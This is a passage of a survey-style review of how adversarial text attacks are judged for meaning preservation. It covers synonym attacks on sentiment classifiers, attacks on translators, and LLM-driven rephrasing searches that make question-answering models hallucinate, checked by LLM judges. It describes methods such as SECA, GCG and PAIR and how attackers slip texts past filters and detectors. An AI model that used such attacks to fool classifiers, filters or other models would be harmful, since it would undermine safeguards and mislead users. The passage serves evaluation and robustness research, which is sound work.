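*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest of these studies, surveyed 378 people about nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each person first saw five altered and five original reviews in random order, without seeing the other version of each. For each one, they gave the sentiment, rated its clarity, and said whether a computer had altered it. Later they saw four altered texts beside their originals and rated whether the meaning had survived, as 1 ("no"), 2 ("somehow"), 3 ("almost") or 4 ("yes").

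| Texts | Right sentiment | Meaning survived (1–4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |

People gave the wrong sentiment for 28% of the altered texts, but also for 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

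People identified the sentiment of TextFooler's texts about as accurately as that of the originals, but they rated the meaning as only between "somehow" and "almost" preserved and found most of the texts suspicious. BAE's texts seemed less suspicious, but people identified their sentiment only slightly more accurately than by guessing. BAE takes its replacement words from BERT, and these tend to read naturally even when they reverse the meaning.

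The sample probably makes the attacks look somewhat worse than they are. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, although attacks often need to change far fewer. The more words had changed, the lower people rated the text's clarity and how well its meaning survived. The faster genetic attack may have come out best partly because it never changes more than 20% of the words.

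Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors, and that people saw fewer errors in heavily altered texts, while LanguageTool found more. Both results may come from a mistake in how the answers were counted. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so a "yes" meant that it had no errors. Counting "yes" as an error would explain both results. The separate question about errors *added* by the attack also suggests this mistake, since the three attacks with the highest rates on the first question have the lowest rates on the second.

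### What an average of 4 can hide

Suppose an attack changes "The tenant may leave in June" to "The tenant must leave in June", and three people rate on a five-point scale whether the meaning survived. Two skim the sentences and give 5. The third notices that a permission has become an order and gives 2. The average is 4, so the text passes. A majority vote would pass it too. The average would be the same if three people each found a paraphrase slightly off and gave it 4.

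Averaging across texts can also hide changes in meaning. If an attack produces three texts with average ratings of 5, 5 and 2, its average is 4 even though one of them changed the meaning. TFAdjusted's 4.06 on IMDB is also an average across texts, and Morris and colleagues don't report how many texts fell below 4. The share of texts rated 4 or higher would be more informative.

Hauser and colleagues object that a minimum similarity set where the *average* replacement is acceptable can also be too strict, because it discards every good replacement below it. People in their study accepted some replacements with similarity well below 0.9.

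The raters also disagreed a lot. In the first test by Morris and colleagues, ten people judged each text by choosing one of five answers, and an average of 5.09 of them chose the most popular one. Random answers would have given an average of about 3.8. Some of the disagreement was probably about the texts, and some was probably due to carelessness. In a trial run, Hauser and colleagues found that many workers accepted replacing "good" with "bad", so they added a clearer explanation and hidden test questions with obvious answers.

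Morris and colleagues did not use such test questions but suggest them for future surveys. Careless answers pull every average towards the middle of the scale. If a fifth of the answers were random, with an average of 3, a text that careful readers rated 4.2 would score 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.96. Yelp's 3.94 may therefore depend as much on how carefully people rated the texts as on the texts themselves. Including a few pairs of identical texts would have shown the highest average to expect from these raters.

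Ratings also depend on whether raters see the original text. They need it to notice, for example, that Tuesday has become Thursday. But a test of whether a text seems suspicious should leave the original out, because the recipient of a real message won't have it.

These choices help explain why results for TextFooler range so widely:

| Study | What people judged | Rule for passing | Share that passed |
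|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Sentiment of a short review, without the original | Matches the correct label | 86% |
| Herel and colleagues | Whether two short film reviews have "similar meaning" | Average of at least 2.5 out of 4 | 43% |
| Herel and colleagues | The same for Yelp reviews | The same | 8% |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one replacement preserves the meaning | Average above 5 out of 7 | 24% of replacements, an estimated 4% of texts |

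Herel and colleagues' figures are the share of successful attacks that people accepted. Their raters had to ignore typing errors and bad grammar, which should have made them more lenient, but they accepted only 8% of those on Yelp reviews. That is close to the 4% that Hauser and colleagues had calculated for Yelp and news texts. The raters accepted 43% for short film reviews, which suggests that the 4% shouldn't be applied to all kinds of text.

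### When a strict standard understates the risk

Someone trying to get an insult past a filter can change its meaning slightly, as long as the target still feels insulted. If the right label is all that matters, the ratings by Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that nearly all of TextFooler's successes on short reviews should count. Morris and colleagues partly agree, writing that some situations call for fewer or looser constraints than theirs.

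An attacker can also choose which texts to use. At a success rate of 5.3%, 1,000 attempts still produce 53 working texts, and a spammer can read those and send only the best, whereas a researcher who reports an average has to include the failures.

TFAdjusted's success rates are also low because its limits block good replacements along with bad ones. With Herel and colleagues' encoder, the ordinary TextFooler had a real success rate of 61.4% on short film reviews, compared with 11.8% for TFAdjusted. Nearly everything TFAdjusted produced was acceptable, but it missed most of the acceptable attacks that TextFooler had found, so its success rate understates how many such attacks exist.

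Looser standards don't suit every attacker, though. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a fake news story that got past a detector after an attack changed its proper names, producing a "Donald Hobo". The story still counts as fake news, but it would hardly convince anyone. Someone spreading false stories needs readers to believe them, so an attack that makes the text clumsy can defeat its purpose even if the correct label doesn't change.

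Strict ratings should also be used to test a claim that a model gives different answers to texts with the same meaning. The 86% for TextFooler can't support that claim, because a reader can recognise a reworded review as hostile without getting the same information from it as from the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues recommend that researchers name the system and attacker they are considering and justify their criteria on that basis.

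## Machine translation, where the output has a meaning too

If an attack changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in a hostile review, a sentiment classifier should give the same answer, but a translator should change its output to name the new day. A different output therefore doesn't prove that the translator made a mistake, since any change in the source sentence's meaning requires a matching change in the translation.

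Early attacks on translators mostly ignored whether the altered input kept its meaning. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, showed that the systems of the time failed on misspelled text that people read without trouble. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, objected that this and similar work had mostly measured the damage to the output. By that measure, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" could count as a successful attack even though the translator had rendered the new sentence correctly.

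### Damage to the source and damage to the output

Michel and colleagues therefore measure both sides. Let x be the original sentence and x̂ the altered one. The source similarity s_src(x, x̂) runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two say the same. On the other side, y is a human reference translation, y_M is the translator's output for x, and ŷ_M is its output for x̂. The target loss is the share of the output's original score that the attack removes:

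$$d_{tgt} = 1 - \frac{s_{tgt}(y,\,\hat{y}_M)}{s_{tgt}(y,\,y_M)}$$

If the translation gets no worse, the loss counts as 0. The attack succeeds when

$$s_{src}(x,\hat{x}) + d_{tgt} > 1$$

or, put differently, when the target loss exceeds the damage to the source, 1 − s_src.

Suppose the translation scored 0.6 before the attack and 0.3 after it, so the target loss is 0.5. If the source similarity is 0.9, the sum is 1.4 and the attack succeeds, because the source lost 0.1 of its meaning while the translation lost half its score. If the source similarity is 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and the attack fails, because the source lost 0.6 of its meaning, which more than accounts for the change in the output.

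A perfect translator would end up at the threshold of 1. Suppose its first translation matches the reference exactly, and it then faithfully translates an altered sentence that keeps 0.4 of the original meaning. The new output should keep about 0.4 of the reference's meaning, a loss of 0.6. Adding this loss to the 0.4 kept by the altered sentence gives 1.

### Six levels of similarity

The formula doesn't specify how to measure similarity. Michel and colleagues treat human judgement as the standard and propose a six-level scale. The examples here are invented, and each is compared with "The doctor arrived on Tuesday with two nurses."

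| Level | Meaning of the two sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Completely different, or one sentence is meaningless | Bananas are cheap this week. |
| 1 | Same topic, different meaning | The doctor refused to come on Tuesday. |
| 2 | Some key information differs | The lawyer arrived on Tuesday with two nurses. |
| 3 | Same key information, different details | The doctor arrived on Tuesday with three nurses. |
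| 4 | Essentially equal, but some wording is unnatural | The dcotor arrived on Tuesday with two nurses. |
| 5 | Essentially equal, and both are well formed | The doctor came on Tuesday with two nurses. |

Unlike the five-point ratings for synonym attacks, which recorded how strongly people agreed that the meaning had survived, these levels describe what has changed.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so the researchers also tested three automatic scores. BLEU counts matching words and word sequences, so "film" and "films" count as different words. METEOR also matches synonyms and words with the same stem, but it needs dictionaries for each language. chrF compares short sequences of letters.

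To see how chrF works, take the reference "lawyers" and look only at sequences of three letters, although the real score uses several lengths. "Lawyers" contains law, awy, wye, yer and ers, and "lawyer" contains the first four. All of the output's sequences appear in the reference (a precision P of 1), and they cover four of the reference's five (a recall R of 0.8). chrF combines the two and gives recall more weight:

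$$\frac{5PR}{4P+R} = \frac{5 \times 1 \times 0.8}{4 \times 1 + 0.8} \approx 0.83$$

BLEU would give no credit for this word. But chrF gives "attorneys" a score of 0, because it shares no three-letter sequence with "lawyers".

People rated 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations. Two raters judged each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. The table shows each score's correlation with the ratings, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none.

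| Sentences compared | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French originals and altered versions | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| The same, character swaps only | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| English references and translations | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

chrF did best, though its lead over METEOR in English was too small to be reliable. Even its 0.59 is modest, since a correlation of that size accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings.

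### Character swaps and near neighbours

Michel and colleagues then attacked translators from French, German and Czech into English. Their white-box attack uses gradients, as HotFlip does, to find the word replacements that should do most damage, and it changes three words per sentence. They compared three rules for the replacements:

- *Any word.* "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") became "construisant faire cela ?", which begins with "building".
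- *Near neighbours.* The new word must be among the ten closest to the old one in the translator's own word vectors. "Pourquoi" became "interrogez" ("interrogate").
- *Character swaps.* The attack swaps neighbouring letters inside a word, and the result must not be in the vocabulary. "Pourquoi" became "Puorquoi". If no swap works, the attack repeats the word's last letter.

These are the average results, measured with chrF, for a French-to-English translator that processes whole words:

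| Replacements allowed | Source similarity | Target loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Near neighbours | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Character swaps | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

Letting the attack choose any word damaged the translation most, but it damaged the source just as much. Restricting it to near neighbours preserved the source only slightly better and made the attack much less effective. Character swaps were the only rule with an average sum above 1 for every language and type of translator tested.

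Swaps work especially well against a whole-word translator, because misspelled words fall outside its vocabulary. When the same kind of translator split words into pieces, the target loss from swaps fell from 0.24 to 0.20. All these figures are averages, so they don't show what share of individual attacks met the condition.

### Training on altered sentences

A developer can try to make a translator more robust by training it on altered sentences paired with the original reference translations. This works only if the altered sentences keep their original meaning. Otherwise, the translator learns incorrect translations, such as "Why do this?" for a French sentence that means "building do this?".

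Michel and colleagues tested this on the whole-word translator from French:

| Training sentences | chrF on ordinary text | Target loss under character swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7 | 23.6% |
| Any-word attacks only | 53.4 | 25.7% |
| Character swaps only | 55.6 | 15.7% |
| Ordinary and character swaps equally | 55.9 | 16.1% |

Training on swaps cut the loss by about a third and barely changed ordinary translation. Training on unrestricted attacks made both results worse, although mixing in ordinary sentences restored the quality on ordinary text. The robustness test used only character swaps, so it doesn't show whether the training would help against other attacks.

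### When a correct translation counts as an error

The condition can fail to exclude a negation when chrF measures the similarity. If an attacker changes "The bridge is now open" to "The bridge is not open", the two sentences share 13 of their 16 three-letter sequences, ignoring spaces, so the source similarity is 0.81. A harmless paraphrase, "The bridge has reopened", would score 0.55.

A good French translator's output changes from "Le pont est maintenant ouvert" to "Le pont n'est pas ouvert". If the first sentence is the reference, the second scores 0.41, a target loss of 0.59. Adding the source similarity gives 1.40, so the attack counts as a success even though the translator got both sentences right.

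The problem here is chrF more than the condition. People would probably rate both the English pair and the French pair at level 1. Dividing by five gives a source similarity of 0.2 and a target loss of 0.8. These add up to 1, so the attack wouldn't pass.

Newer scores have a similar problem. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, kept each translation fixed, corrupted its reference, and recorded how far the score fell. Typing errors lowered chrF by 19.7 points out of 100, while a reversed negation lowered it by 5.3. XCOMET, a neural network trained on human quality ratings, gave scores 0.33 lower for the typing errors and 0.07 lower for the negation. The typing errors changed more of the text, affecting 30% to 90% of it, but a reader can correct them and can't recover a missing "not". COMET, a related score, seems to handle rewording better. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained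 Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found that paraphrases and synonyms hardly affected it in Indian languages, but it had limitations when the structure or meaning changed.

Kim and colleagues also report that replacing names in the reference with wrong ones raised chrF by 43 points. Wrong names shouldn't add that many matching letters. The increase would make sense if the altered references had been derived from the translations being scored, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

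The reference can be a problem even when nobody tampers with it, because many other translations may be just as correct and the reference itself may be wrong. In the translation competitions of 2022 to 2024 that Kim and colleagues examined, between 19% and 87% of the human reference segments contained an error, depending on the language pair. They also scored sound German translations against a second human translation. chrF's correlation with human ratings was 0.14 when that second translation had no errors and −0.16 when it did.

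The same weakness appears in an attack that Michel and colleagues present as a failure, although by any sensible reading it worked. They changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which any French reader would understand. The translation went from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month. But the reference translation was "This is from July, 1969", which shares "This is" with the broken output, and the target loss was zero. The source similarity was only 0.54 because two misspellings affect much of a short sentence.

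Adding the two scores also gives a point of source similarity the same weight as a point of target loss. An attack with a source similarity of 0.55 and a target loss of 0.5 passes, although the altered sentence may mean something quite different. In a long sentence, changing one word might leave the similarity at 0.98, so the attack would pass with a loss of only 0.03, which a harmless rewording could cause.

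*Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) states the condition as a separate minimum for each side. If the minimum source similarity were 0.8, an example with a similarity of 0.55 would fail however badly the output was damaged. The bridge example, at 0.81, would still pass.

### Translating back again

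Another approach drops the original reference translation and allows the source sentence to change meaning. A second system translates the output back into the source language, and the researcher compares the result with the altered sentence. If the round trip loses much more of the altered sentence than of the original, the altered sentence counts as adversarial.

Lai and colleagues point out that the error may come from the second system, which translates the output back. In their example, the attack changes "huge" to "light" in a Chinese sentence. The translator renders the new sentence well, but the second system translates the result back badly. They therefore also translate the output into the source language and back again. If it survives this round trip, the second system is probably sound, and the error came from the translator under attack.

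Their thresholds vary widely between language pairs. For English into German or French, the first round trip had to lose over 50% more than with the original sentence, but for Chinese into English, 1% more was enough. They also measured every loss with BLEU, which penalises a correct synonym as heavily as a wrong word.

### Newer translators

Character swaps have become much less effective. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) misspelled random words in ordinary sentences and estimated how many COMET points, out of roughly 100, a translation system would lose if every word contained a swap. The estimated losses from French into English were 66.0 points for an older system trained on one language pair, 20.8 for NLLB, which covers 202 languages, and 5.9 for GPT-3.5. All three scored between 89 and 90 on clean text.

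One multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters did nearly as badly as the older system, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The swaps were random, and an attacker who chose the worst ones would do more damage. When NLLB and GPT-3.5 made mistakes, their English stayed fluent, so someone who can't read the French would have little reason to suspect an error.

Recent papers on attacks don't always give results for the input and the output equal prominence. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) measure relative loss in BLEU and chrF, and claim to beat earlier attacks on translation by up to 0.64 and 0.62. These headline figures cover only the output, so we can't tell from them whether the attacks met the condition. The preprint also has "XX" in place of one of its success rates, which is a reason to treat its numbers with caution.

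### Harder texts with a different meaning

Other researchers rewrite sentences because translation systems now do too well on the standard tests. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to make English texts harder to translate. Ten German speakers rated how accurately each translation reflected the English text beside it, from 1 to 100. The average was 56.5 for the original texts and 41.3 for the rewritten ones. Ratings for grammar fell by only 2.6 points and for naturalness by 7.1, so clumsy English probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

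Nobody asked the raters whether the rewritten text kept the original's meaning, and the training penalized changes in meaning but did not rule them out. A rewrite lost 0.8 points of reward if its sentence vector had a cosine similarity below 0.70 to the original's, but lowering the predicted translation quality by 0.16 made up for that loss. In one example, an "attempt to flog poshness to the little people", which means selling luxury to ordinary people, became a "shot at slumming it with the common folk", which means living like them.

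Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, abandon the original meaning. Their method turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". The altered texts lowered average translation quality from 0.93 to 0.82, as measured by a version of XCOMET that needs no reference translation.

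These are fair tests of a translator, because each output is rated and scored against the new source. But the Marta sentence can't meet the condition that Michel and colleagues set, because its source similarity is 0 on the human scale and the target loss can't exceed 1. Someone building a test needs only a sentence that translators get wrong, whereas an attacker who wants a particular message mistranslated has to preserve its meaning in the source.

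Translated computer code can be checked by running it, which is more reliable than comparing its wording with a reference. *SoK* (2025) tests language models that translate programs from one programming language to another, and it measures the relative drop in working translations after the source program is altered. The altered source still needs checking. Renaming a variable doesn't change a program's behaviour, but one of the two benchmarks also deletes parts of the program's structure, and a faithful translation of what remains may rightly behave differently from the original program.

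## Rewriting by language models, checked by language models

Synonym attacks replace words but keep the sentence's structure, and the results are often clumsy. A large language model can rewrite the whole sentence fluently, so the attacker's main difficulty shifts from grammar and naturalness to making sure the meaning has not changed. A fluent rewrite can add, drop or shift a claim without the awkward wording that might alert a reader.

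Textual entailment offers a way to test for this. Suppose the original sentence is "The clinic closed in June after a fire."

| Rewrite | Does it follow from the original? | Does the original follow from it? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a fire, the clinic closed in June. | Yes | Yes | None |
| The clinic closed in June after an electrical fire. | No | Yes | Adds a claim |
| The clinic closed in June. | Yes | No | Drops a claim |
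| The clinic closed in July after a fire. | No | No | Shifts a claim |

A test in one direction would miss either the addition or the omission, so researchers need to test in both. An attack can produce thousands of rewrites, too many for people to read, so researchers often use an LLM judge to run the test. An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or compares texts in place of people.

### Searching for a harmful rephrasing

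Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio used such a judge in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) to test models that answer questions from a supplied passage. An intrinsic hallucination is an answer that the passage doesn't support. They kept the passage fixed and changed only the question's wording, so any new error had to come from the wording.

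They adapted several existing attacks. One of them, SECA, has a version that needs only the target's answers:

1. *Propose.* A language model writes several rephrasings of the question.
2. *Check equivalence.* Another model compares each one with the original and discards any that adds or omits information or doesn't read coherently.
3. *Query the target.* The target answers the remaining questions from the same passage, and an LLM judge scores each answer on five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it contradicts the passage.
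4. *Keep or discard.* The search keeps up to five of the rephrasings with the least faithful answers, rewrites those, and repeats for up to 30 rounds.

In one example, the original question was what would most likely happen after farmers in Wyoming hunted the hawks that were eating their chickens. The target, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, correctly answered from the passage that the chickens would have fewer diseases. The rewritten question was about "the most probable subsequent event" after ranchers eliminated the hawks, and the model replied that it couldn't answer from the passage.

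At the end, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged every result. An attack counted as successful only if the original question got a faithful answer, the rewrite got an unfaithful one, and the two questions were equivalent. These are the success rates of SECA against five commercial models:

| Target | Company filings | General topics | Deliberately false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
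| GPT-5-nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

The false passages test whether a model follows a text that contradicts what the model learned in training. Models often failed this test even before the attack. GPT-5-mini answered 72% of the original questions faithfully and 22% of the rewritten ones.

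Rewriting whole questions worked much better than replacing single tokens. Sharma and colleagues also ran GCG, a white-box attack that swaps one token at a time, on five small open models. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 27%, depending on the model and the texts, while a version of SECA that uses the target's probabilities reached 15% to 61%. SECA's questions were also more natural. On company filings with Llama 3.1 8B as the target, their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 72, compared with 400 for GCG's questions.

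These figures have several limitations. The table's caption gives 100 examples per collection, but every accuracy for commercial models is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50. In 22.7% of the successful SECA attacks on commercial models, the "hallucination" was a response in which the target hedged, declined to answer or claimed to lack information. Sharma and colleagues report no control with a single ordinary paraphrase of each question, which would show how much of the damage came from the search. They tested mainly smaller models without extended reasoning and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

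### Rewrites that ask something else

The judge in this study had to decide whether two questions were "semantically equivalent". Under its instructions, each question should entail the other, the rewrite should keep all key information, and both should have the same correct answer.

The judge was a much stricter filter than the sentence encoder that GCG used during its search, which is unsurprising because encoders easily miss a reversed meaning. In a small test on two models, Sharma and colleagues varied the minimum cosine similarity. With a minimum between 0.75 and 0.95, GCG fooled the target on at least 92% of the questions, but the judge rejected so many rewrites that the final success rate never exceeded 16%. Even at 0.99, the judge rejected at least three quarters of the apparent successes.

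Some changes in meaning still seem to have passed. Sharma and colleagues print nine examples of attacks, and at least four arguably ask a different question. Three of those are easy to compare:

| Original | Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| What was the initial suspected cause of the 2017 Pohang earthquake? | What was the leading theory for what triggered the 2017 Pohang earthquake? | "Initial" has gone |
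| Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital? | Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry? | New condition |
| … total number of shares of common stock … | … total number per share of common stock … | Different quantity |

In all three cases, the target replied that it couldn't answer from the passage. That may have been the right response. The earthquake passage explains that officials first suspected one fault and later blamed another, while a research institute blamed an unknown fault. This makes clear which fault people initially suspected, but not which theory was leading. The quoted part of the Hercules passage lists kinds of competitor, such as venture debt funds, but names no companies.

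The judge probably missed these differences partly because it was given only the two questions. A judge can't reliably tell whether two questions have the same correct answer without the text that contains the answer. For example, "initial suspected cause" and "leading theory" look interchangeable until someone reads a passage in which they differ.

The instructions also allowed a rewrite to add information that was important to the question and didn't contradict it. Strict entailment in both directions would rule that out, because the original doesn't entail the added information.

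### What kappa measures

To validate the judge, Sharma and colleagues gave two people 150 randomly chosen examples and the judge's own instructions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. In this invented example, a judge and a person compare 100 pairs of texts:

| | Person: same meaning | Person: different meaning |
|---|---|---|
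| Judge: same meaning | 52 | 8 |
| Judge: different meaning | 8 | 32 |

They agree on 84 pairs, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.84. But each of them calls 60% of the pairs the same. If they handed out their answers at random in those proportions, they would both say "same" for 36% of the pairs and both say "different" for 16%, so the chance agreement p_e is 0.52. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieve:

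$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.67$$

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is very common. If both raters called 90% of the pairs the same, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 84% would give a kappa of only 0.11.

In the real test of equivalence, the judge agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other. The judge's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.634. With 150 examples, each figure could easily be off by about 0.1, so the differences between them mean little.

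This doesn't show that either the judge or the people were right. Suppose an expert rereads the 52 pairs in the example that both raters called the same and finds that ten of them had subtly changed. Kappa is still 0.67, because it depends only on the two raters' answers. But if the person was right about the eight pairs that only the judge passed, 18 of the judge's 60 passes were wrong.

Human agreement is also a low standard. With the proportions in the example, a kappa of 0.634 means two people disagree on about 18 pairs in 100. At least one of them must be wrong each time, so they average at least nine mistakes each, plus any they share. People agreed more when they judged whether answers were faithful to the passage (a kappa of 0.79), so equivalence seems harder to judge.

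Precision, the share of the judge's "equivalent" verdicts that a human annotator confirmed, is more useful than kappa for estimating how many bad rewrites get through. It was 81.5% for one annotator and 89.3% for the other, so about 19% of the rewrites that the judge passed had changed the question according to the first annotator, and about 11% according to the second.

### What other judges were asked

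Guo and colleagues, whose 2026 attack swaps synonyms instead of rewriting sentences, asked GPT-4o a different question. It read each altered text and chose its sentiment or topic, and they counted how often the answer matched the correct label. They call this the consistency rate. They also measured GPT-4o's accuracy on the original texts:

| Texts | GPT-4o correct on originals | GPT-4o correct on altered texts |
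|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% |
| News articles | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.4% | 94.7% |
| Long film reviews | 93.3% | 91.9% |

The drop of 25 percentage points on short reviews may have occurred because the attack changed the sentiment, or because it fooled GPT-4o as well as the classifier it was built against. Both probably contributed, since the attack by Guo and colleagues also worked on a version of GPT-4o, and their human volunteers often misjudged the altered short reviews.

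The consistency rate measures only whether the altered text keeps its label. GPT-4o also reported whether it fully understood each altered text. It reported full understanding of only 15.5% of the news articles, although it gave the right topic for 87.4%. That 15.5% was the best score among the five attacks that Guo and colleagues compared in this way, which shows that synonym swaps are still far from fluent writing.

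A similarity rating can also miss added content or a change in tone. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) studied how stylistic edits to a chatbot's answers affect the scores that LLM judges give them. They describe the edits as preserving meaning, and a language model rated most of the edited answers as more than 90% similar to the originals. But one kind of edit adds a citation to a book that doesn't exist, and another makes the tone strongly cheerful.

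An invented citation takes up one line of a long answer, so it barely affects the overall similarity, but it adds the false claim that a published source supports the answer. It would fail a two-way entailment test, because nothing in the original implies that the cited source exists. A cheerful tone can also change a claim, as when "the medical trial met its target" becomes "the medical trial was a wonderful success."

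Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *S1-EC*, attacked fast models that choose between fixed options, such as allowing or blocking an action, by adding misleading text to the input. They then had three LLM judges check 400 successful attacks to see whether the original answer was still correct under the task's rules. GPT-5 judged the original answer still correct in 97.0% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 96.5% and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in 96.75%, an average of 96.75%.

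No people took part in the check, and the judges only had to decide whether the added text should affect the answer. That text obviously says something new, so 96.75% isn't the share of texts that kept their meaning. The three judges rejected similar numbers of the 400 texts (12, 14 and 13), but not always the same ones. Going by the figures for each group of tasks, between 17 and 39 texts were rejected by at least one judge.

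The results of these studies therefore can't go into a single ranking:

| Study | What the judge decided | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The sentiment or topic of the altered text | Any change that leaves the label alone |
| Sharma and colleagues | Whether two questions are equivalent | A difference that matters only in the light of the passage |
| Yang and colleagues | How similar two answers are | A short false claim in a long answer |
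| Wang and colleagues | Whether the correct answer is unchanged | New claims that shouldn't affect the answer |

### When the judge resembles the target

An LLM judge may misread the same sentences as the model under attack, especially if the two are the same model. In the study of rephrased questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was both the judge and one of the targets. In the study of fixed options, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash was both a judge and the default model for writing the attacks.

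A judge that shares a weakness with the target model can make the target seem more robust than it is. If the target misreads a good paraphrase of a question, the judge may misread it too and reject it as a different question, so a successful attack goes uncounted. The judge may also accept the target's unfaithful answer. A judge that shares a weakness with the model writing the attacks is more likely to make the target seem less robust than it is, by approving a change in meaning that the writer also failed to notice.

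Sharma and colleagues tested whether the Gemini judge favoured Gemini's own answers by comparing its judgements with those of two people. Kappa was 0.83 and 0.89 for Gemini's answers, and 0.81 with both people for GPT-5-nano's, so the judge was about equally reliable on both. This test covered only the faithfulness of answers, and they report no similar check on the equivalence of questions, where the judge was less reliable to begin with.

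Wording can also sway a judge. In the study by Yang and colleagues, stylistic edits typically raised LLM judges' scores by one to two points on a nine-point scale, and they raised scores even on questions of fact, where style shouldn't matter. Those judges were rating quality, not equivalence, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a judge may give the more polished rewrites that language models have brought to these attacks more credit than their content deserves.

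### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

Even a judge with a low error rate can let through many false successes, because the attacker keeps only the rewrites that fool the target. A rewrite that changes the question often changes the answer too, so rewrites that the judge wrongly accepts are more likely than valid ones to count as successes.

Suppose a judge passes 1,000 rewrites, but 5% of them changed the meaning and are invalid. Suppose also that a valid rewrite fools the target 2% of the time and an invalid one 20% of the time. The 950 valid rewrites then produce 19 successes, and the 50 invalid ones produce 10. About a third of the successes are therefore false, even though the judge was wrong about only 5% of the rewrites it passed.

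In general, if e is the share of passed rewrites that are invalid, and an invalid rewrite is r times as likely as a valid one to fool the target, the false share of successes is

$$\frac{er}{er + (1-e)}$$

| Invalid share of passed rewrites | Equally likely to fool the target | 3 times as likely | 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 15% | 15% | 35% | 64% |

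The error rate in the bottom row is close to the one that the two annotators' answers imply for the equivalence judge. At that rate, a third of the successes are false if invalid rewrites are only three times as likely as valid ones to fool the target.

Nobody has measured r for these attacks, but the results for GCG suggest that it can be large. When the encoder's limit was loose, the search fooled the target on nearly every question, but nearly all of those apparent successes had changed the question's meaning. Changing the meaning was evidently much easier than finding a paraphrase that fooled the target.

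Repeated attempts add to the problem. If each proposal had an independent 5% chance of changing the question's meaning and still passing the judge, 30 proposals would include at least one such mistake 79% of the time. Rewrites of the same question resemble each other, so the chances aren't independent, but a long search still gives the judge many opportunities to err. In PAIR, another attack that Sharma and colleagues adapted, the model that writes the rephrasings also receives a large penalty whenever the judge rejects one, which pushes it toward changes that the judge misses.

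Not every false success inflates the success rate, because if the judge had caught the changed question, the search would have continued and might have found a valid one. For GPT-5-mini on the false passages, if a third of the successes were false, the rate would still be at least 46%, compared with the published 70.3%.

The measured share of false successes depends on which examples researchers check. Sharma and colleagues drew their 150 examples from across models, attacks and collections of questions, and they don't report the judge's accuracy on successful attacks alone. Wang and colleagues sampled only successes, but used other language models to check them. Having people read a random sample of the successes, with the passage available and without knowing the judge's decision, would give a more direct estimate.
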